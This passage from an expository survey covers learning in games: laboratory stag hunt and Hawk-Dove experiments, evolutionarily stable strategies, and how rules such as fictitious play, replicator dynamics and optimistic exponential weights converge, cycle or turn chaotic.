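Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tested whether people behave alike in stag hunts with the same threshold, as they would if only the pattern of best responses mattered. In all three of the games they used, the threshold was 0.8, and a stag hunter got 45 with another stag hunter and 0 with a hare hunter. The games differed in what a hare was worth, and so in how much a player gained by choosing the better strategy. Each game had 64 subjects in eight groups, who played 75 rounds against randomly chosen members of their group. In the table, p is the probability that the other player hunts stag.

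| Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Advantage of stag over hare | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50(p − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 25(p − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 15(p − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who collected data from eight stag hunt experiments. The last row also includes data from a later experiment with an equivalent game.

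Best-response dynamics and fictitious play treat the three games as identical. Under replicator dynamics, players who start at the same point follow the same path in each game, but at speeds in the ratio 50 to 25 to 15. The results partly support these predictions. The average share of players hunting stag started below 80 per cent in every game and then fell, as the shared threshold predicts, and it fell faster where the incentive was larger. But first-round choices already differed between games by more than 20 percentage points, before any learning. By round 8, the share hunting stag ranged across groups from 0 to 75 per cent in the first game and from 38 to 100 per cent in the last.

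The three games also differ in how safe hare is, which could explain the first-round choices. Hare brings between 35 and 40 in the first game, so it is almost a safe choice, but anything from 12 to 42 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes a follow-up experiment designed to separate the effect of this difference from that of the incentive. When the researchers made hare safer relative to stag but kept the incentive constant, many more subjects chose hare. When they raised the incentive without changing the relative riskiness, subjects chose stag and hare as often as before. Subjects with larger incentives did follow best responses more closely and react more to past play, which Battalio and colleagues had also found. Incentives therefore seem to affect how people learn, while the safety of hare seems to affect their initial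 choices.

Dal Bó and colleagues then asked what predicts whether people hunt stag. Their eight earlier experiments had 970 subjects and 18 versions of the game. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 versions and stag in only two. In those two, nearly everyone hunted stag by round 8. In the other 16, the share hunting stag in individual sessions ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so people can coordinate on stag even when hare is risk-dominant.

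Dal Bó and colleagues varied the payoffs more systematically. They had students at Brown University play 16 stag hunts at once on the same screen, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each, while the other two payoffs varied across the games. Each entry below gives the threshold for hunting stag, then the percentage of students who hunted stag in the first and last rounds.

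| Hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | gets 30 | gets 20 | gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.80: 60 → 50 | 0.86: 51 → 21 | 0.89: 39 → 11 | 0.91: 40 → 9 |
| 65 | 0.44: 73 → 84 | 0.55: 56 → 36 | 0.62: 47 → 20 | 0.67: 44 → 10 |
| 45 | 0.31: 84 → 96 | 0.40: 74 → 80 | 0.47: 59 → 40 | 0.53: 43 → 19 |
| 25 | 0.24: 84 → 97 | 0.32: 81 → 96 | 0.38: 73 → 91 | 0.43: 63 → 57 |

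The basins of attraction predict that stag will spread if the share of players choosing it in the first round is above the threshold, and decline if the share is below. This is correct in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, stag started above the threshold but declined. A simpler prediction, that play moves towards the risk-dominant strategy, is correct in 14. Neither predicts how far play moves, and pooling the sessions hides large differences between them. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, where stag is risk-dominant, more than 90 per cent of players in one session ended up hunting stag, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in another.

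Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag. The size of stag's basin, which they define as one minus the threshold, was a better predictor. Across the 16 games, it had little effect on how often people chose stag when hare was risk-dominant, but a large effect when stag was. Two of the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern for cooperation in indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, using the basin of grim trigger instead of stag's. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results, because subjects paid in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people act as if they were risk-neutral, ended up making similar choices.

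The other games on the screen did affect play. When 134 new subjects each played only one of two games from the table, far more of them hunted stag. In the game with a threshold of 0.62, where hare is risk-dominant, the share hunting stag rose with experience to a high level, but it had fallen to 20 per cent among the subjects who played all 16 games. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the heavier mental load caused the difference, so they gave other subjects a single game with five strategies and five pure equilibria. These subjects behaved like those who had played a single two-strategy game.

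## Anticoordination games: one population or two

When Row and Column learn separately, an anticoordination game behaves like a coordination game with one player's strategies renamed. This renaming is impossible when all players share a single role. If animals from one population contest food with each other, no animal is Row or Column, so "hawk" has to mean the same thing for both sides of every contest. In a single population, learning leads to the mixed equilibrium in an anticoordination game but not in a coordination game.

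### Hawk-Dove in one population and in two

Let x be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk gets −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average, and a dove gets 1 − x. The advantage of being a hawk is therefore 1 − 2x, and replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The share of hawks rises when it is below 1/2 and falls when it is above. A population that starts with 90 per cent hawks has 51 per cent after about 8.4 units of time. Every starting share between 0 and 1 leads to an even mix of hawks and doves.

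The Stag Hunt in one population gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), which moves the population away from its mixed equilibrium at 3/4. Both cases follow from the general form for a symmetric game with a mixed equilibrium,

dx/dt = 4A · x(1 − x)(x − x*).

If A is negative, as in anticoordination games, the population moves towards x*, and if A is positive it moves away.

Now suppose there are two populations, and members of one only ever meet members of the other. Let x and y be their shares of hawks. Then

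dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If the first population starts with 51 per cent hawks and the second with 49 per cent, the first is 99 per cent hawks and the second 99 per cent doves after about 11 units of time. The hawks then get 2 each and the doves 0, whereas everyone gets 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium. The doves are worse off, but a dove who became a hawk would get −1.

If the two populations start with the same share of hawks, their shares stay equal, and both equations reduce to the one for a single population. The one-population model is therefore the diagonal x = y of the two-population square. In Hawk-Dove, paths approach the saddle along this diagonal and leave it in the perpendicular direction. In the Stag Hunt, paths leave the saddle along the diagonal, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable with either one population or two.

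Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, show that these predictions hold under any continuous process in which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads, not only under replicator dynamics. A single population moves to the mixed equilibrium, while two populations move to a pure equilibrium once one has a larger share of hawks than the mixed equilibrium and the other has a smaller share.

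### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists usually describe stability in a single population without writing down a learning process. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as part of work he had begun with George Price. The idea is that if nearly everyone uses the strategy, a few mutants who use another one do worse. Write E(p, q) for the payoff of strategy p against strategy q. Then p is an ESS if, for every other strategy q, either

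E(p, p) > E(q, p),

or

E(p, p) = E(q, p) and E(p, q) > E(q, q).

The second condition covers mutants who do as well against the majority as the majority does against itself. It requires them to do worse than the majority does in the rare contests against mutants.

A mixed equilibrium always relies on the second condition, because every strategy does equally well against it. If q is the mutant's probability of playing strategy 1, the difference in payoffs against the mutant is

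E(x*, q) − E(q, q) = −4A(q − x*)².

This is positive for every mutant if A is negative. The even mix in Hawk-Dove is therefore an ESS, and the 3/4 mix in the Stag Hunt is not. Neither pure strategy is an ESS in Hawk-Dove, since a dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −1, and a hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get 1.

### Selten's result on roles

Animals in a contest can often see some difference between them, such as which one arrived first. In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a 1978 working paper published in 1980, Reinhard Selten concluded that no mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable when strategies can depend on such roles and two opponents never have the same role.

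Suppose each animal owns the territory in half its contests and intrudes in the other half. A strategy now consists of two probabilities of playing hawk, one for each role. Suppose the population plays hawk with probability 1/2 in both roles, and a mutant always plays hawk as owner but still plays it with probability 1/2 as intruder.

Against the majority, the mutant does exactly as well as everyone else. When two mutants meet, the intruder still plays hawk half the time, so the owner again does just as well by always playing hawk. The second condition requires the majority to do strictly better than mutants against mutants, but the two tie. The same construction works in any game and for any mixture in any role, because a mutant who changes behaviour in only one role always faces an opponent in the other role, where mutants behave like the majority.

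Mutants that only tie with the majority can still accumulate by chance. Once owners play hawk more than half the time, intruders do better as doves, which makes hawk still better for owners. The population ends with one of two conventions: the owner fights and the intruder gives way, or the reverse. Both are stable because each role's action is strictly the best reply to the other's.

The role need not make an animal stronger or the territory more valuable to it. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) summarised the result as showing that a visible difference between the contestants can settle a contest by convention, without fighting. Each animal then averages 1 over the two roles, instead of the 1/2 it gets at the mixed equilibrium, as long as the animals agree about who is the owner. If each thinks it is the owner, both play hawk.

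Roles act as a signal that coordinates the two players. In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring it. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that the outcomes of evolutionarily stable strategies in Selten's model are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which a player always does worse by ignoring the recommendation. These include more than the two conventions. In Hawk-Dove, for instance, a hawk could meet a dove in 80 per cent of contests and two doves could meet in the rest. An animal whose role tells it to play dove then faces a hawk with probability 2/3, so it does best to comply.

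### Two learners who start alike

Two learners are like two populations with one member each, so they should also split into a hawk and a dove. Wang and colleagues prove this for exponential weights in symmetric anticoordination games. If the players start with different mixed strategies, they converge to a pure equilibrium for any step size. If they start with the same strategy, they make the same change in every round, and they converge to the mixed equilibrium if the step size η is below 8/(|a − c| + |b − d|), which equals 4 in Hawk-Dove.

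The same formula explains both parts. Under exponential weights, each round changes Row's log odds of playing hawk by −k(y − x*) and Column's by −k(x − x*), where

k = η(|a − c| + |b − d|).

Near the mixed equilibrium, each round multiplies the sum of the players' deviations by 1 − k·x*(1 − x*) and the difference between them by 1 + k·x*(1 − x*), so the difference always grows. In Hawk-Dove, k is 2η, so with a step size η of 1 the difference grows by half each round. If Row starts by playing hawk with probability 0.5001 and Column with probability 0.5, their probabilities are about 0.66 and 0.34 after 20 rounds, and Row's is above 0.999 after 30.

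The sum shrinks only if k is below 2/(x*(1 − x*)). With larger steps, identical players overshoot the equilibrium by more each time. If x* is 1/2, this bound is the same as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. Otherwise it allows larger steps. Suppose a hawk who meets a dove gets 4 instead of 2. The mixed equilibrium moves to 3/4, and the theorem guarantees convergence for step sizes below 2, although identical players converge for step sizes up to 2.67. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) gives this exact threshold for a model with the same equation.

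### Steps above the bound

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied what can happen when identical players take large steps. In their game, two drivers choose between two roads, and the cost of a road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Each driver prefers the road the other doesn't take, so this is an anticoordination game.

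In their first example the roads are equally good, and the updates are exactly those of Hawk-Dove with a step size of 5. From almost every starting point that the players share, they end up in a two-round cycle. In Hawk-Dove terms, both play hawk with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare this to two drivers who keep switching to the other road at the same time. Each player averages about 0.25 per round, half the payoff at the mixed equilibrium.

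In the second example, one road's cost is 1.4 times the other's. The updates match Hawk-Dove with the prize of 4 and a step size of 6, so x* is 3/4 and k is 24. If both players start with a 0.4 probability of playing hawk, that probability is 0.9997, 0.88 and 0.24 over the next three rounds. If both start at 0.5, it is 0.998, 0.51 and 0.997. The first path ends below its starting point and the second ends above, so some starting point between 0.4 and 0.5 returns to itself after exactly three rounds.

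By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a three-round cycle in a one-dimensional system like this implies cycles of every length. It also implies an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart. Mathematicians call this Li-Yorke chaos. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* that it occurs for every x* other than 1/2 if the steps are large enough. If x* is exactly 1/2, the worst outcome is the two-round cycle.

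Under Li-Yorke chaos, the chaotic starting points can be so rare that a random choice would never hit one, so a typical path need not look random. Bielawski and colleagues point to cases where x* is a fraction m/n in lowest terms and the steps are large enough. Almost every shared starting point then leads to a cycle of n rounds. For x* = 3/4, the players approach a cycle in which they almost certainly play hawk in three rounds and dove in the fourth. At intermediate step sizes, Bielawski and colleagues found other behaviour numerically. For example, typical paths never settle in a case near k = 31 and x* = 0.375, and cycles of four and six rounds coexist at k = 26 and x* = 0.3868.

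The average of x still approaches x*, with an error that shrinks like one over the number of rounds. The log odds of a path between 0 and 1 stay within fixed limits and change by −k(x − x*) each round, so the deviations from x* must nearly cancel over time. The average payoff does not approach its equilibrium value in the same way. When both players play hawk with probability x in Hawk-Dove, each expects 1 − 2x², so swings around 1/2 can only lower the average payoff.

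The cycles and chaos occur only if the two players start at exactly the same point. Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the players differ at all, the one initially more likely to play hawk ends up always playing hawk and the other always dove, at any step size. Their proof covers every symmetric anticoordination game, because they all have the same equation for given k and x*. Along the two-round cycle with a step size of 5, a small difference between the players' log odds grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round, so a difference of one in a million becomes large within about 17 rounds. The cycles and chaos are therefore a poor prediction of how two separate players will behave.

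They matter more in models of a single population. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies a continuum of drivers who all use the same rule, so there is no second player to break the symmetry. More traffic magnifies the cost differences, which has the same effect as a larger step. The paper proves that enough traffic produces chaos for any number of roads, except when there are two roads with equal costs. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) review later work in which complex behaviour still occurs when drivers learn at different speeds, while fading memory sometimes prevents chaos. Their own model adds a shared belief about the risk of a rare accident on one road. In it, play that starts near the equilibrium can converge to it, while other starting points lead to cycles or chaos.

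The cycle and the chaos above also depend on the exact form of the update rule. Exponential weights multiplies a strategy's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the strategy's cost. A linear version multiplies it by 1 minus ε times the cost, which is nearly the same for small ε. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version converges in every congestion game for any ε that keeps these factors positive, including the values that produced the cycle and the chaos.

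### Hawk-Dove in continuous time

Earlier experiments gave little support to the prediction that two populations split. Oprea and colleagues describe one by Friedman in which two populations stayed near the symmetric mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent. Subjects played each game for 10 to 16 rounds, which may be too few to show a long-run tendency.

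Oprea and colleagues let subjects at the University of California, Santa Cruz, switch between hawk and dove whenever they liked during two-minute periods. Two hawks got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 15 and the dove got 3. The mixed equilibrium has two thirds hawks. The experiment had eight sessions of 20 periods, with 12 subjects in each session except one, which had 10. In half of the periods, a subject's earnings depended on everyone else's current choices. In the other half, the subjects were split into two groups, normally of six, and earnings depended only on the current choices of the other group. The instructions described both arrangements, but the subjects did not know which one was in use, and the screen gave no obvious clue.

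| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of hawks | 67% | 50% (all in one group) |
| Observed share of hawks | about 67% within seconds | rose to 67% or more, then fell about halfway to 50% |
| Gap between the groups at the end | 23 points | 60 points |
| Earnings at the end, as a share of the maximum | 55% (predicted 56%) | 77% (predicted 100%) |

Chance would produce a gap of 21 points between two groups of six who all played the mixed equilibrium, so the 23-point gap in the first column is no sign of a split. The 60-point gap in the second is strong evidence of one, especially as the same people were in the same groups in both arrangements. The split was still incomplete after two minutes, with an average of one to two hawks left among the doves and about one dove among the hawks. In the one-population periods, individuals mostly did not randomise. Many specialised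 in hawk or dove, and the mixture came from the population as a whole.

Each period began with randomly assigned choices, which let Oprea and colleagues test whether the starting point decides which group becomes the hawks. The start influenced the outcome when it put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. If it favoured the group that had become the hawks in the last period, that group did so again about 90 per cent of the time. If it favoured the other group, either outcome was about equally likely. When both groups started on the same side of two thirds, the start made no detectable difference and the previous pattern usually returned. The subjects' history therefore mattered as well as their current position, although the equations include only the current position.

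### Partly mixed matching

Most real populations are only partly mixed. Traders may bargain mostly within their village and sometimes with visitors. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied such cases by putting weight κ on contests with the other group and 1 − κ on contests within one's own. A player uses the same strategy in both kinds of contest. When κ = 0, each group is a separate single population, and when κ = 1, the model becomes the two-population model.

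The mixed equilibrium is stable as long as κ is below 1/2. If one group has slightly more hawks than the other, its members meet more hawks in their own group and fewer in the other. The first effect shrinks the difference between the groups and the second widens it, so stability depends on which has more weight.

When κ is above 1/2, one group becomes all hawks, but the other does not necessarily become all doves. With the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, a member of the second group is indifferent between hawk and dove when two thirds of opponents are hawks. If κ is 0.6, hawks from the first group make up 60 per cent of that member's opponents, and the second group supplies the remaining hawks needed for indifference when one sixth of its own members are hawks. If κ exceeds 2/3, the first group supplies enough hawks by itself and the second group should contain only doves. The intermediate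 case, with κ between 1/2 and 2/3, disappears if the mixed equilibrium is at 1/2, as in the Hawk-Dove game used here.

Benndorf and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Düsseldorf, in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Each session went through six values of κ in a different order, with 210 seconds and new groups for each value. The table shows the gap between the groups' shares of hawks in the last 60 seconds.

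| Weight κ on the other group | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | between 0 and 0.13 in every session |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The two-population and one-population predictions both hold under moderate mixing. The change between them came later and was more gradual than in theory, and when the mixing parameter was 0.6, half of the sessions still looked like a single population. In the treatments where the theory predicts two thirds hawks, the observed share of hawks was somewhat lower.

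Nearly all of the shortfall at κ = 1 came from the dovish group. The hawkish group was more than 99 per cent hawks in five sessions and 96 per cent in the sixth, while the dovish group still had up to almost 20 per cent hawks. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of the dovish group played hawk at a loss in the hope of pushing play to the other pure equilibrium, where their group would earn more. At κ = 0.8, the groups did swap roles several times in some sessions.

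## Discoordination games: what each learning rule does

In a discoordination game, one player would gain by switching at each of the four pure outcomes, so the players can't settle on one, as two populations playing Hawk-Dove can by dividing the roles between them. Play cycles around the mixed equilibrium, and the learning rule determines whether the cycles shrink, stay the same size or grow. The table compares the rules in Matching Pennies, where each player chooses Heads with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. The error is the distance between a player's average strategy and 1/2 after T rounds (or T units of time, for replicator dynamics).

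| Rule | What play does | Error of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response dynamics | repeats a cycle of four rounds | order 1/T |
| Fictitious play | runs in longer and longer streaks | order 1/√T |
| Replicator dynamics | follows a closed loop | order 1/T |
| Exponential weights, constant step | spirals out to the edge | order 1/√T |
| Smoothed fictitious play | settles at 1/2 | order 1/√T |
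| Optimistic exponential weights | spirals in to 1/2 | order 1/T |
| Optimistic fictitious play | spirals in to a short cycle | order 1/T |

### Best-response dynamics

Suppose both players start with Heads. Row wins and stays with Heads, while Column switches to Tails. Column then wins and stays with Tails, so Row switches to Tails. Column switches back to Heads, then Row does, and the cycle starts again. Play follows the circle of arrows in the preference graph.

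Each player plays Heads in two rounds out of four, which matches the equilibrium only by coincidence. If Row's prize for two Heads rises from 1 to 3, Column's equilibrium probability of Heads falls to 1/3. The best-response arrows do not change, so Column still plays Heads half the time, and Row averages 1/2 per round instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. Best-response dynamics cannot find a mixture that depends on the size of the payoffs, because the players respond only to the payoffs' ranking.

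### Fictitious play

Suppose each player initially believes that the other plays Heads with probability 3/4 and counts this belief as one round of experience. Play then comes in runs during which neither player changes their action.

| Rounds | Row | Column | Winner | Row's belief that Column plays Heads, at the end | Column's belief that Row plays Heads, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Column | 0.38 | 0.88 |
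| 2–3 | Tails | Tails | Row | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4–6 | Tails | Heads | Column | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 7–10 | Heads | Heads | Row | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 11–15 | Heads | Tails | Column | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 16–21 | Tails | Tails | Row | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The outcomes come in the same order as under best-response dynamics, but each run of the same outcome is one round longer than the last, because a player switches only after the opponent's average has crossed 1/2. The beliefs still spiral in toward 1/2, because the total number of rounds grows faster than the length of the runs. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, both beliefs are within 0.01 of 1/2, and Row is in the middle of playing Heads 201 times in a row.

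The length of a run grows like √(2T), so the largest error of the averages is about 0.7/√T. The continuous version of fictitious play has no such delay, which explains the faster rate of 1/T derived earlier. Christopher Harris proved that rate in 1998, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of fictitious play after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T in every zero-sum game. The conjecture holds when each player has two strategies, but Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct larger games in which the error shrinks as slowly as one likes. In their game with 20 strategies per player, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Earlier slow examples by Daskalakis and Pan relied on an awkward way of breaking ties, but in the new games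 each player has a single best response in every round after the first.

### Replicator dynamics

Under replicator dynamics the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, so play stays on one closed loop. One trip around takes 6.3 units of time close to the centre, 8.0 on the loop through (0.9, 0.5) and 12.1 on the loop through (0.99, 0.5). Players on a wide loop spend most of their time nearly certain to play one of their two actions.

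The earlier argument from log odds shows that each player's average over a full lap is exactly 1/2. It also shows how far off the average can be at other times. Over any period of length T,

average of y = 1/2 + (change in Row's log odds)/(4T).

On the loop through (0.9, 0.5), Row's log odds stay between −2.2 and 2.2. They can change by at most 4.4, so Column's average strategy over time T is always within 1.1/T of 1/2.

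When play slips from one loop to another, nothing pulls it back. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every zero-sum game has a single attractor, which depends only on the preference graph. In Matching Pennies the graph's arrows connect all four outcomes, so the attractor is the entire square. Repeated small disturbances can carry play from any point to any other.

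Continuous-time learning in a two-by-two game can't become chaotic. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) cites the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, which limits the long-run behaviour of a two-dimensional system to points and cycles. The theorem does not cover learning rules that move in discrete steps.

### Exponential weights

Exponential weights follows replicator dynamics in straight steps, and a straight step along a curve ends outside it. Let p and q be the small deviations of x and y from 1/2. Near the centre, one round with step size η gives

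p(t+1) = p(t) + ηq(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) − ηp(t).

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(p² + q²), so each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²).

| Step size η | Growth per round | Rounds per lap | Growth per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 628 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 63 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 13.6 | 4.5-fold |
| 1 | 41% | 8 | 16-fold |

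Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, the next two peaks in Row's probability of Heads are 0.85 after 15 rounds and 0.99 after 34.

The same thing happens far from the centre. Plotted against the two players' log odds, the function −ln[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)] forms a bowl, and each step of exponential weights is tangent to the bowl's level curve. The bowl curves upwards everywhere, so each step ends higher up. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, call half of this quantity the energy. Continuous learners conserve it.

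*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that the outward movement occurs in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. It also occurs when the players use different step sizes, when the steps shrink over time, and under related rules such as gradient ascent. In Matching Pennies, for example, if the step in round t is 1/√t, the growth factors near the centre multiply to about √T after T rounds. With a step of 1/t, their product stays below 2, so the spiral stops widening but doesn't close.

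Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) show in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that strategies still diverge from equilibrium when players choose their moves at random. In each round, each player draws a move from their strategy and learns from the payoffs against the opponent's move. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, players who use exponential weights don't even stay reasonably close to the equilibrium.

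Yet the averages in Matching Pennies converge, for much the same reason as under fictitious play. The formula for the average of y still holds if we replace 4T with 4ηT. Each lap widens the path of the log odds by a roughly constant amount, but wider laps take longer, so the log odds grow only like √T. The formula divides them by 4ηT, so their effect on the average shrinks to zero as T grows.

### Smoothed fictitious play

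Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, looked for a form of fictitious play in which the strategies themselves could converge. Following an idea of John Harsanyi's, they let each player's payoffs vary a little at random from round to round, with only that player seeing the variation. A player then has a definite preference in almost every round, but the choices look random to the opponent.

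If the variation takes the common logit form and ε measures its size, Row plays Heads with probability

1/[1 + exp(−4(ȳ − 1/2)/ε)],

where ȳ is Column's share of Heads so far. Ordinary fictitious play jumps from 0 to 1 as ȳ crosses 1/2, but this probability changes smoothly. If the beliefs approach 1/2, so do the strategies. The beliefs do approach it, because the eigenvalues derived earlier for this process, −1 ± i/ε, have a negative real part. Fudenberg and Kreps published a proof in 1993 for two-by-two games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, and Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch extended the result in 1999 to games with several equilibria.

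Convergence can take a long time if the variation ε is small. Near the centre, an error in a belief produces an error 1/ε times as large in the strategy. Because the players' moves are random, each belief is typically off by about 0.5/√T after T rounds. If ε is 0.1, the strategies are typically off by about 5/√T, so it takes about 10,000 rounds to bring them within 0.05 of 1/2.

With a large ε, however, the players generally settle at a point that is not quite the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies the two points coincide because of the game's symmetry. But if Row's prize for two Heads is 3 and Column's stakes are double, the equilibrium is x = 1/2 and y = 1/3. With ε = 1, the players settle at about x = 0.56 and y = 0.38.

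### Optimistic rules

Learners who use exponential weights overshoot because they respond to the opponent's strategy in the last round. If they could respond to the payoffs of the coming round, their distance from equilibrium would shrink by a factor of √(1 + η²) instead of growing by it. Although they can't know those payoffs in advance, they can guess them.

Under an optimistic rule, a player counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast for the next round. Once that round is over, the player replaces the forecast with the actual payoffs. Under optimistic exponential weights, Row's log odds therefore change by

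η × (2 × latest advantage of Heads − the advantage in the round before).

This is the latest advantage plus its latest change. If Column has been drifting towards Tails, Row treats the drift as likely to continue and starts to turn before Column's probability has crossed 1/2.

Near the centre of Matching Pennies, each round now multiplies the distance by

√[(1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2],

which is close to √(1 − η²) when η is small. With a step size of 0.1, the distance shrinks by 27 per cent per lap, whereas under plain exponential weights it grows by 37 per cent. The formula holds for steps up to 1/2, and the spiral turns outwards again above about 0.58. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the strategies converge under this rule in larger zero-sum games too, if the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small.

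The forecast also works without small steps. Fictitious play is the extreme case of exponential weights in which the step size is infinite, so the player always chooses the strategy with the highest total payoff so far. Optimistic fictitious play counts the latest payoffs twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect by each player's regret, which is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy against the opponent's actual moves minus the player's own total. In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' regrets divided by the number of rounds, T, equals the sum of what each could gain by switching away from their average strategy while the other kept theirs.

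The runs in the table of fictitious play give each player's regret. After 5,050 rounds, Row has won 2,550 and lost 2,500, for a net payoff of 50. Column has played Heads 100 times more often than Tails, so Row would have earned 100 by always choosing Heads and has a regret of 50. Column has lost 50 and would have broken even by always choosing either face, so Column's regret is also 50. Their combined regret of 100 is about √(2T), where T is the number of rounds, and it keeps growing.

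If the same players use optimistic fictitious play, they switch one round earlier. Each run then lasts one round, play repeats the four-step cycle of best-response dynamics, and total regret never exceeds 2. If they start with stronger and more lopsided beliefs, the runs are long at first, but each is shorter than the last until the players reach the four-step cycle.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the total regret stays below a constant in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, however the players break ties. The constant depends on the payoffs but not on T. They also find that taking turns, which prevents the mismatching in coordination games, does not keep regret bounded here as a forecast does. When players take turns in Matching Pennies, the regret of fictitious play still grows at least as fast as √T from nearly every starting point.

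| Regret in two-by-two zero-sum games | Plain | Optimistic | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights and related rules, with suitable finite steps | at most order √T | constant | at most order T^(1/5) |
| Fictitious play | at most order √T | constant | at least order √T in Matching Pennies |

It is not known whether optimistic fictitious play has constant regret in larger zero-sum games. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with 50 strategies per player and random payoffs, its average regret was 13, compared with 177 for plain fictitious play.

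Constant regret is a result about averages and doesn't guarantee that the strategies in each round converge. Optimistic fictitious play chooses a pure strategy in every round, so its strategies never converge to the mixed equilibrium. The strategies of optimistic exponential weights do converge to it, but sometimes only after a very long time.

### How slow the inward spiral can be

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, found a family of two-by-two games in which optimistic exponential weights takes as long as one likes. A number δ sets the payoffs, and with δ = 0.01 they are:

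| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Row wants to mismatch and Column wants to match. At the equilibrium, Row plays strategy 1 with probability 0.990 and Column plays it with probability 0.495. The trouble is that Column gains at most 0.01 by playing strategy 1 instead of 2 when Row almost always plays strategy 1, but loses 1 by doing so when Row plays strategy 2.

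Suppose both players start at 1/2. Column quickly moves towards strategy 2, and Row responds by moving towards strategy 1. Column should now return towards 0.495, but its advantage from doing so is at most 0.01 per round, so its log odds change very slowly. Meanwhile, strategy 1 gives Row a higher payoff, and Row's log odds of playing it keep rising. In a simulation, Row's probability of playing strategy 2 fell to about e⁻⁵⁰, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

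Once Column passes the equilibrium, Row should play strategy 2 more often. But Row's log odds first have to fall by as much as they rose over hundreds of rounds or more, while Column keeps moving in the same direction. The players end up far from equilibrium again and begin another, somewhat smaller cycle.

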